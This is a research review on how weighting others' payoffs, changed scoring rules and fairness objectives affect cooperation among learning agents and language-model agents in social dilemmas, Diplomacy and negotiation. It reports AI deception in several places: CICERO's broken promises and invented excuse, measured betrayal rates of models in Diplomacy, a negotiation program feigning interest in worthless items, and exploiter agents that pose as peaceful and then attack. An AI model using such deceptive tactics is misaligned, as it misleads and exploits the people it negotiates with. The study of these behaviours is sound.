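Better prediction did not make selfish agents cooperate. Two agents with λ = 0 never reached mutual cooperation, with or without the learning module, while two agents with λ = 0.6 and the same module reached it in 95% of rounds. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner and valuing the partner's outcome are separate components.

The conclusion is right, but the experiment could hardly have produced a different result for agents that look one move ahead, because defecting is a selfish player's best move in a single round, whatever it predicts others will do.

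Learning did help slightly near the threshold. With the partner's λ fixed at 0.7, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent with a λ of 0.4. This is a little puzzling because, under the formula, an agent has less reason to cooperate as it becomes surer that its partner will. The learning agents also receive a bonus for moves that reveal the partner's λ, and Albarracin and colleagues have not yet isolated the bonus's effect.

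The effect of deeper planning depended on the partner. When one agent planned three moves ahead and its partner, with the same λ, planned only one, mutual cooperation fell from 19.5% to 14.1% at λ = 0.3 and from 52.9% to 46.1% at 0.4, but barely changed at 0.5 and above. These partners hardly responded to the agent's previous move, so cooperating now did little to make them cooperate later, while the gains from defecting added up over the longer plan.

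The result was the opposite against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's last move. An agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when planning one move ahead and in 94.7% when planning two. Its own payoff rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 per round.

The low starting figure is to be expected, because an agent in the range between 0.2 and 0.4 defects when it expects cooperation and cooperates when it expects defection. Against tit-for-tat, it therefore tends to alternate, cooperating in about half the rounds. If it looks one move further ahead, it sees that each defection will make its partner defect in the next round.

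### How repetition restrains a selfish planner

The same reasoning works with no concern for the other player at all. Suppose a planner with λ at 0 looks two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat, which is about to cooperate. It compares four plans by its own payoff alone:

| Plan | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
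| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, then defect | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. But when the next round comes, the planner looks two rounds ahead, finds the same four totals and cooperates again. It keeps putting off defection until it reaches a round it knows is the last. A planner that looks only one round ahead would defect at once, so in this case deeper planning protects the other player.

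If nobody knows which round will be the last, a selfish planner can have a reason to cooperate throughout. A planner that defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round if it goes back to cooperating. Cooperating throughout is the selfish planner's best reply when the chance of another round is above two thirds.

A known final round can undo this when both players are selfish and reason perfectly. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so cooperating in the round before earns no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Willis and colleagues therefore find that a known, finite number of rounds leaves the required amount of sharing unchanged. Even with no fixed end, repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, because two players who both expect permanent defection still have no reason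 to change.

The protection also depends on whether the other player can notice a defection and respond. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained selfish learning agents against fixed partners in a coin-collecting game. The agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with one that resembled tit-for-tat, and both sides then earned higher payoffs. A selfish planner therefore treats the most generous partners worst. A customer who buys only once, or a supplier too short of cash to refuse, is in much the same position as the partner that always cooperates.

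Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't prove that an agent is selfishly planning for future rounds. A selfish planner should cooperate less as the chance of future rounds falls. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, the models' cooperation in repeated games did not change with that chance.

### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Researchers had been adding other players' rewards to learning agents' objectives since at least 2017. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) did this for games in which cooperating is the better choice as long as the partner cooperates too. It also warned that a partner may exploit such an agent in a social dilemma.

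*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty for unequal results instead of a constant weight, with a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two players, an agent that is ahead loses β times its lead, and an agent that is behind loses α times its shortfall. Hughes and colleagues compare the first penalty to guilt and the second to envy.

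This objective is a version of the λ-weighted one in which the weight depends on who is ahead. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β) × its own payoff + β × the other's, so β corresponds to λ. An agent that is behind puts a negative weight on the other's payoff. In a single round of the 3, 0, 5, 1 game, an agent with β above 0.4 cooperates if it expects cooperation. If it expects defection, it defects, because cooperating would leave it with a payoff of 0 and an envy penalty. It therefore neither exploits cooperators nor lets defectors exploit it, provided that its forecast is right. However, two such agents both defect if each expects the other to.

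Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy in two video-game-like worlds where five players each earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so picking too many can empty a patch permanently. Players in both games can give up 1 point to take 50 from another player. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

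Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five came to clear large amounts of waste regularly. It helped only a little in Harvest. Envy had no such benefit in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five could make picking sustainable by fining players who took too much. The fines used up a huge part of the group's reward.

Results were strongest with α = 5 and β = 0.05. These values can't be compared with the threshold of 0.4 because the game applies the penalties at every step to running totals of recent rewards.

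Part of the improvement came from the timing of the penalties. Picking the last apple in a patch brings an immediate reward, but the harm comes much later, and learning agents have trouble connecting the two. The penalties for guilt and envy came straight away, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared. So the agents cooperated partly because the penalties made up for their difficulty in learning from distant consequences, not only because their objective counted others.

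Guilt did not end exploitation in these richer games. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable" because the method worked only in groups made up of such agents.

### Agents with a preferred split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed another measure from psychology, social value orientation, which expresses how a person prefers to divide rewards as an angle. At 0° a person wants rewards only for themselves, at 45° an equal split, and at 90° rewards only for others. They gave each agent a target angle and penalised it when the split between its own reward and the average of the others' differed from that target.

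They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives average total returns, with an equality score in brackets, where 1 means every agent earned the same.

| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
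| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The agents at 45° did surprisingly badly, given that a weight of 0.5 is enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But they are penalized for departing from a target split, which is a different objective from maximizing a weighted sum. When everyone in a group collects almost nothing, the split is already equal, so the penalty gives them little reason to clean the river.

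The pure altruists produced high total reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some still had to eat them, so a small number specialised in collecting the reward while most worked for the group.

McKee and colleagues argue that mixed populations do better than uniform ones. In the Harvest variant, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage of the best mixed populations may come partly from their average angle.

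*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) gives a version closer to λ. The agent weights its own reward by the cosine of the angle and the others' average reward by the sine, and maximises the sum. For two players, 45° then corresponds to λ = 0.5, and the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to about 14° and 34°. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a separate preference for fairness.

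Putting more weight on others can leave some of the group's members worse off. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma that lets a player sacrifice its whole payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, while the sacrifice gives the other player 21 and the planner 0. A planner that maximises the total always chooses the sacrifice, since 21 is more than 20. With the λ-weighted objective and a cooperative partner, cooperation is the best choice only when λ is between about 0.33 and 0.48.

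### Measuring the threshold in larger games

In complicated games nobody can work out the required weight by hand, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained the agents to be selfish, then made them share a growing part of their rewards equally with the others, and looked for the point at which the group reached its best performance. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits.

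With seven players, the agents could keep 29% to 33% of their own rewards in a version of Harvest and 25% to 29% in a version of Cleanup. At the lower end of these ranges, an agent still weighted its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as each other player's in Harvest, and twice as heavily in Cleanup. In one Cleanup run, an agent only cleaned, picking no apples and getting its reward from its share of the other players' apples.

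These estimates come from five training runs per game and depend on where training starts. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards other players, also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more, but took longer.

People and language models give some weight to their partners' interests even when nobody sets that weight. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a model to decisions made in pairs and found an average weight on the partner of 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. These weights may not be on the same scale as λ, and individuals varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to how any one of them would treat a partner.

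Willis and colleagues also found a game in which sharing rewards did not help. In Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms pay only the player who eats them, while green ones pay everyone a little. Eating either kind makes more of the same kind grow, so a selfish player does best in the long run by eating green ones and benefiting when others eat the new ones. With ordinary training, the agents ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, because the benefit of eating green ones arrives many steps later. They learned to eat green ones when Willis and colleagues started them alone and gradually added other players, with each agent still keeping all of its own reward.

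## What changes when Diplomacy is scored on welfare instead of conquest?

Putting weight on others' payoffs makes an agent less selfish. Another approach leaves every agent selfish but changes what earns it points. Researchers have tried this with Diplomacy, a 1959 board game in which seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and each centre a player owns can support one army or fleet. In Spring and Fall, players negotiate in private, then issue their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't bind them to their promises. In Winter, players who have gained centres may build units, and players who have lost centres must remove units. The first player to hold 18 centres wins.

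Only one player can win, so an alliance helps its members by hurting everyone else. The seven payoffs always add up to the same total, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other, and total welfare can't measure how well the group has cooperated.

### Three changes to the rules

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed three rules. After each Winter, a player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years rather than when a player reaches 18 centres. There is no single winner, because each player tries to collect as many points as it can. Players may disband units freely in Winter, and they never lose points already earned.

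Suppose two neighbours hold 5 centres each. One keeps 5 units and earns nothing, while the other keeps 1 unit and earns 4 points a year. In the fourth year, the armed power takes 3 of its neighbour's centres and disbands all but 1 of its units. From then on it earns 7 points a year and the neighbour earns 1. The table compares their totals with what each would have earned if both had kept 1 unit throughout.

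| Length of game | Attacker | Neighbour | Each power under lasting peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 years | 21 | 15 | 24 |
| 8 years | 35 | 17 | 32 |

In the six-year game, the attacker would have scored more by disarming at the start. In the eight-year game, the attacker scores more by going to war, although the war lowers the combined total from 64 to 52. Each year's combined points equal the number of centres players own minus the number of units they keep. Capturing a rival's centre therefore moves a point between players, while disbanding a unit adds a point to the total.

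The rules reward peace more, but each player still gives no weight to the others' welfare. Mukobi and colleagues prompted each language model to maximise its own points.

### Why disarmament needs a threat

When everyone else has disarmed, a player with a few units left can take undefended centres. Peace is stable only if the others can rearm and leave the attacker worse off. Mukobi and colleagues prove that this is possible on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player starts with one unit in a home centre, next to an unowned centre, and all the unowned centres border one another. Each player takes its neighbouring centre on the first turn, then waits until the Winter of an agreed year, when they all disband their units. If one player departs from this plan, the others seize its centres.

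A player with 2 centres earns 1 point a year while it keeps its unit and 2 a year after disbanding it. In a ten-year game, each player finishes with 20 points if all of them disarm in the first Winter, but only 11 if they wait until the last Winter.

Waiting to disarm is easier to enforce than disarming in the first Winter. If everyone waits, the only tempting way to cheat is to disarm early, and the other players still have units to take the cheater's empty centres. If everyone disarms in the first Winter, the others must rebuild and coordinate against a player that has kept or rebuilt its army. Both plans are Nash equilibria. In the ten-year game, the proof fails only for disarmament in the eighth Winter, because a cheater can then take enough centres to come out ahead before the others have time to retaliate.

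A threat also has to be credible, meaning the other players would carry it out. Each unit they rebuild lowers their score by a point a year, though the centres they seize may offset some of that. A Nash equilibrium does not require punishment to be worthwhile once somebody has cheated, a limitation that Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge.

On the real map, players can also dispute who gets which centres. When two players border the same unowned centre, giving it to either can produce an efficient equilibrium, but each player would rather have it. Mukobi and colleagues expect such disputes in the Balkans, where several powers can reach the same centres. They have not proved that the full game has a peaceful equilibrium. Diplomacy players who commented on the rules thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would agree on peace early and stick to it, though none had yet played the variant.

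### Language models under the two scoring rules

Mukobi and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4, along with GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. The same model played all seven powers. Games normally lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and they ran each condition five times.

The measure of cooperation is Nash welfare, the product of the players' average yearly points. It is reported as a seventh root, which puts it on the same scale as one player's points. For comparison, a hand-written program gives 5 centres to each of six powers and 4 to Italy, then disbands every unit in the first Winter, which yields about 4.8 points per player per year. GPT-4 scored highest among the language models. Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the others did not.

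In the welfare games that Mukobi and colleagues read closely, the GPT-4 players took unowned centres, exchanged promises of peace and soon began to disband units. When Austria and Turkey both sought Bulgaria, Austria gave way. Attacking another player never came up in their private reasoning.

Under the standard rules, players captured centres from one another much more often. GPT-4's players planned joint attacks on third parties and described their own invasions as defensive. In one game, Austria told Russia it was leaving Galicia as a demilitarised zone, but ordered its army there into Ukraine and a second army into Galicia.

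### How much of this was the scoring?

The prompt changed along with the scoring. The welfare prompt explained the points, described them as investment in citizens' welfare and suggested that a player with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. The standard prompt contained none of this. A model might therefore have disarmed because it worked out that peace would earn more points, or because the prompt suggested it.

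Mukobi and colleagues varied the prompt, and in one version they renamed the points "Oppression Points". But they ran the full set of variations only on Claude Instant 1.2, which had the lowest Nash welfare of all the models, so we can learn little from the results about why GPT-4 disarmed.

Later experiments suggest that a prompt's wording can strongly affect how models play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) kept the standard scoring but rewrote the prompt to push models to attack. The share of orders in which the model Mistral-Small held its position fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 9 games out of 10 as France, up from 3. The new prompts also included more examples of useful orders, so the aggressive language may not explain all of the change.

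Game length is a smaller concern, because Mukobi and colleagues compared the two rule sets at several lengths. But the welfare version introduced the fixed ending, the yearly points and the absence of a winner all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Five runs per condition are also too few to detect small differences.

The choice of model also affects the results, since GPT-4's players fought far less than human players typically do, even under the standard rules. The difference between the two games is still evidence that the welfare version encourages peace, but it does not measure how much scoring alone contributes.

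### What happened when one player attacked

To test whether the peace could survive an attacker, Mukobi and colleagues built exploiters that switch between two programs. An exploiter starts as an ordinary GPT-4 player and exchanges assurances with everyone else. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them or three years have passed, it switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy without messages, and starts conquering. When it holds more than ten centres or only two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points.

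A single exploiter profited at the other players' expense. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did.

The size of these gains is uncertain, and the method probably overstates them. Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each choice of exploiter, compared it with the average of five peaceful games, and reported the largest gain among the powers or pairs they tried. A lucky game could therefore have raised the reported gain.

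The players' messages are harder to explain away. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre and built three new units. France, with one unit left, told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing. Austria noted Germany's aggression but still disbanded its only unit. In another game, Turkey lost all its centres and, in its private reasoning, still described disbanding as a successful way to maximise its points.

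The exploiter collected the points it was supposed to collect under the rules, so this is an externality gap rather than a Goodhart effect. The victims had disarmed, as the peaceful equilibrium requires, but they never carried out the punishment needed to sustain it.

The language models of 2023 also struggled to attack well. Mukobi and colleagues first prompted them to exploit the other players, but this was much less effective than using the specially trained program.

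### CICERO and its broken promises

In 2022, a year before the welfare variant, Meta introduced CICERO, the best-known Diplomacy program and the first to reach human-level play in the full game with negotiation. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and chose its own moves in response. The language model then wrote messages to fit those moves.

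Meta's researchers wanted CICERO to be largely honest with the people it played against. Tying its messages to planned moves helps, because an offer of support should then reflect a real plan to give it. But the planner could choose different moves later in the game, so CICERO could still attack a player after sending a promise that matched its plan at the time.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, hold CICERO to a stricter standard, under which a player must also keep its promises. They argue that it broke deals, planned deceptions in advance and lied. Playing as France, it made a commitment that, on their reading, it never intended to keep. As Austria, it attacked a human playing Russia after agreeing not to. When a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it made up a story about a girlfriend to explain its absence.

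Some of these cases are more damaging than others. The attack on Russia is compatible with a sincere promise followed by a change of plan. The French promise is more serious, because it would mean that the link between CICERO's messages and its plans had also failed. The girlfriend story may come more from CICERO's training on human players' messages than from any strategy. Park and colleagues chose their examples to show that CICERO could deceive people, so the examples don't show how often it did.

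It is also unclear how much CICERO's talking contributed to its success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) confirmed that CICERO could win most games, but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), however, the expert player Zijlstra recalls that CICERO learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase.

### Do newer models keep their word?

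CICERO and the models in the first welfare experiments are now several generations old. Duffy and colleagues tested newer models that had no special training for the game. In eight games per model, they had GPT-4o identify the promises made by the model playing France and judge whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between.

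| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates, and they suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Accidental failures to give promised support could explain part of the pattern, because failing to act counted as breaking a promise. They also report that untrained models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. Breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes a deliberate move, so Kimi-K2's 49.3% is stronger evidence of betrayal than the higher figures for support. The reliability check was also limited, because it compared GPT-4o only with itself at different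 randomness settings, and the agreement was moderate.

Breaking more promises did not clearly lead to higher scores. In 20 benchmark games each against six copies of Devstral-Small, Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, with margins of error of about 3 points. The scoring rewards survival, supply centres and early victory.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, at 41.2, and stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these good relations made it less likely to attack its allies, so they ran the same test without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit if negotiation helped Kimi-K2 more than o3. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning, found that negotiation often hurt the play of OpenAI's o1,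 so negotiating may also interfere with a model's planning.

Duffy had organised earlier Diplomacy games for the media company Every. According to the audio edition of Every's report, o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, while Anthropic's Claude models chose peace even when it meant certain defeat. These are anecdotes rather than measured rates, but they suggest that models can behave very differently under the same conquest scoring.

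In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, controlled all seven powers in four-year games of the welfare version, with five runs per condition. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged random ones or none. Mukobi and colleagues had also found that welfare tended to rise with the number of message rounds.

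Mohammed and colleagues also made some players negotiate through translation programs. Conflicts and failed orders were more common in games where a program turned "disarmament" into "armament", though welfare barely changed. None of these games included an exploiter, so we can't tell from them whether a 2026 model would defend itself in the situation where GPT-4 kept disarming.

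## What do negotiating agents do when only their own deal counts?

Diplomacy players can break any promise they make. Most commercial negotiations instead end in a binding deal that takes effect only if both sides accept it. Suppose A and B are dividing two items. A values the first at 8 and the second at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Product |
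|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Each takes its favourite | 8 | 7 | 15 | 56 |
| Each takes the other's favourite | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| B takes both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If A's agent scores only A's payoff, it prefers to take both items. If it scores the sum or the product of both payoffs, it prefers to give each side its favourite. The second deal lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by 7, so under the λ-weighted objective, a weight of about 0.22 on B's payoff is enough to make A's agent prefer it. Scoring the sum or the product requires knowing B's values, which B may misstate unless the negotiation rules reward truthful reports.

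A may not get its preferred deal, in which it takes both items, because B gains nothing from that deal and so loses nothing by refusing it. If A predicts a refusal, its best remaining deal gives A 8 and B 7, which is also the deal with the highest sum and product of payoffs. B's ability to refuse can therefore restrain a selfish agent much as concern for B would, if B is willing to walk away and A expects it to.

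### Someone who is not at the table

Suppose A and B can add a clause that is worth 1 to each of them but leaves an absent third party 5 worse off. For example, they might agree on night deliveries, which save both firms money but keep a neighbour awake. With the clause, A gets 9 and B gets 8, so their combined total rises from 15 to 17. The total for all three falls from 15 to 12, because it includes the neighbour's loss.

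The neighbour has no chance to refuse the clause. An agent will accept it whether the agent scores deals by its own payoff, the sum of the negotiators' payoffs or the product of those payoffs, which rises from 56 to 72.

Joint surplus, the combined gain of the parties to a deal, is therefore also a proxy if it is used to measure the good of everyone affected. A marketplace operator that scored agents on joint surplus, hoping to benefit the public, would have a proxy gap here. The same gap would be an externality gap for two principals who care only about their own gains. Negotiation experiments usually score only the negotiating parties, so they would count the clause as an improvement.

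### How an agent came to feign interest

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built an early program that learned to negotiate in ordinary English. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player sees only what the items are worth to it, with the whole set worth 10 points, and both score zero if they don't agree. The researchers collected 5,808 human negotiations over such items and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

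They then optimized the program for its own score in two ways, reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, the program negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its own final score. They kept the copy fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both sides learned. In planning, the program drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

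The table shows the average points for the program and its partner, counting a failed negotiation as zero, and the share of conversations that ended in a deal.

| Program | Against the imitator | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 (87.9%) | 4.7 and 5.8 (76.5%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 (89.9%) | 4.3 and 5.0 (67.3%) |
| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 (92.9%) | 5.2 and 5.4 (72.1%) |
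| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 (94.4%) | 4.6 and 4.2 (57.2%) |

The score against the imitator was a proxy for the score against people, and the last two rows show a Goodhart effect. Planning alone improved both scores. Adding reinforcement learning to planning raised the score against the imitator from 7.3 to 8.3 but lowered the score against people from 5.2 to 4.6, slightly below the imitator's own score against people. The people's average also fell, from 5.4 to 4.2.

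The program did well when it got a deal, averaging 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. But it tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often took nothing rather than give in. The imitator conceded much more easily. The program also annoyed people by opening messages with "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that those words usually came near the end of conversations in the training data, so the program's simulations wrongly predicted that the partner would accept.

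The best-known result is that the program pretended to want items it didn't value. In one conversation, it and a person were dividing four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the program, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. This looked like a concession because the program had also asked for the books, which were worthless to it. It scored 10 and the person scored 6.

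Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this, though they gave no rate. Nobody designed the tactic. People in the training conversations were generally honest, so the imitator was unlikely to produce a misleading message, but the planner got no points for honesty. Lewis and colleagues call this learning to deceive, although a search for high-scoring messages can find the tactic without any model of what the other person believes.

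The deal was a good one in this case. The person valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2, so no other division had a higher sum, product or minimum of the two payoffs. But the person could not have known this, and the same tactic can win concessions that an honest partner would not get. Language models running simulated shops have since lied outright to suppliers.

### Rewarding fairness or joint gain

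Few experiments change a negotiator's objective while keeping the negotiation the same. Two of them reuse the game with books, hats and balls.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, blamed the original program's stubbornness on its practice partner. That partner had learned to imitate human conversations, about 80% of which ended in agreement, so it accepted almost anything. The researchers trained six agents, varying both the objective and the partner. The selfish agents' reward was their own points. The fair agents' reward was their own points minus three quarters of any gap between the two sides' points, whichever side was ahead. This is the guilt and envy formula with both weights at 0.75. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people.

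| Objective | Practice partner | People's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

On average, people earned 5.73 points with the fair agents and 5.16 with the selfish ones. The fair and selfish agents' own points did not differ significantly, so fairness did not clearly reduce what the agents earned.

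Surprisingly, the selfish agent in the last row, which had practised against another selfish agent, left people with more points than any fair agent did. During practice, a conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and both sides scored zero, so an agent facing a stubborn partner could learn that some concessions raised its own score, much as the selfish learners in the coin-collecting game did.

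The difference between 6.18 and 5.87 may be due to chance, since the averages are uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. But this agent's human partners did far better than those of the other two selfish agents, so the objective alone did not determine how well people did.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained the language model GPT-3.5 on three objectives: its own points, the sum of both players' points, and its own points minus the other player's. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the conversations that scored above average.

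Before training, the model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. Training on its own points raised each copy's average from 0.4 to 5.8, a joint total of 11.6. Training on the sum of both copies' points raised the joint total to 12.1. The two totals were almost the same, probably because the model mainly had to learn how to complete a deal at all.

The quality of the deals differed more. After ten rounds, 89.6% of games under the joint objective ended in an outcome where neither player could gain without the other losing, compared with 46.0% under the selfish objective. In games with people, the joint objective did worse, at 38.0% against 49.0%. It also led to fewer completed deals with people, 64.0% against 76.5%. Human error explains part of this, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

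The third objective, which scores each player by its lead over the other, failed. Under this objective, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the two-item example, the deal worth 8 and 7 would score 1 for A and −1 for B, so B would do better with no deal. Models trained this way got better at agreeing with their own copies, but they routinely failed to reach agreements with people and did not improve against GPT-4.

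### Fair agents on a shared road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) changed the objective through the prompt instead of through training. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and both ran on the model Gemma 3 12B. Each claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole. Any space that neither claimed went to waste. Aggressive agents were instructed to get as much road as possible, and fair agents were instructed to find a division fair to both sides.

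Agents negotiated 135 times under each combination of objectives, for up to five rounds each time. Two aggressive agents agreed 31.9% of the time and two fair agents 99.3%. An aggressive agent and a fair one agreed 83.7% of the time when the fair agent represented self-driving cars and 54.8% when it represented human drivers.

Fair agents sometimes conceded so much that they left road unclaimed. Only 73% of their deals used more than four fifths of the road, compared with 98% of deals between aggressive agents. But aggressive agents agreed so rarely that only 31% of their negotiations ended in a deal that used that much. When a negotiation failed, the rules still divided the whole road in proportion to traffic, but reduced its value by about a third for the delay.

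An agent's view of what was fair depended on the information it had. The figures above come from negotiations in which both agents had notes on traffic flow and safety, including a statement that human drivers need more space. With these notes, a fair agent representing human drivers cited safety margins to justify larger claims, and it reached agreement with an aggressive opponent in 54.8% of negotiations. Without the notes, the rate was 70.4%.

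Fairness did not prevent bluffing either. In one negotiation between two fair agents, the self-driving side privately aimed for 65% of the road but claimed 70%, which the rules allowed.

The prompts also described aggressive agents as assertive and fair ones as less aggressive in bargaining, so some of the difference may come from the assigned personality rather than the objective. The results cover only one small model.

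### Language models that give too much away

An agent told to maximise its own payoff may still be bad at it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with purpose-built Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents revised their estimates of the other players' values after each acceptance or refusal and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

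Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth the same to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades. Each player's payoff was the increase in the value of its chips.

The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, in some cases five chips for one, and proposed trades that would leave them worse off more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. These early trades also used up chips that the models could have exchanged on better terms later.

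So the most selfish agents produced the largest gain for the group. A trade needed another player's consent, the Bayesian agents accepted only trades that benefited them, and the game couldn't harm anyone outside it. When the others refused a greedy offer, the agent who made it lost little more than a turn. Selfish bargaining is much less safe when the other side can't judge an offer or, like the timber supplier, is in no position to refuse it.

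Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may make language models conciliatory, but they could not establish the cause. They also kept the three groups apart, so we can't tell how much a Bayesian agent would take from a language model. Both language models date from 2024, and two newer ones they tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

### Knowing what the other side wants

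The timber program used its knowledge of the supplier's position to find the lowest price the supplier would take. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. On the payoff scale, 0 is the point at which an agent should walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

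| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

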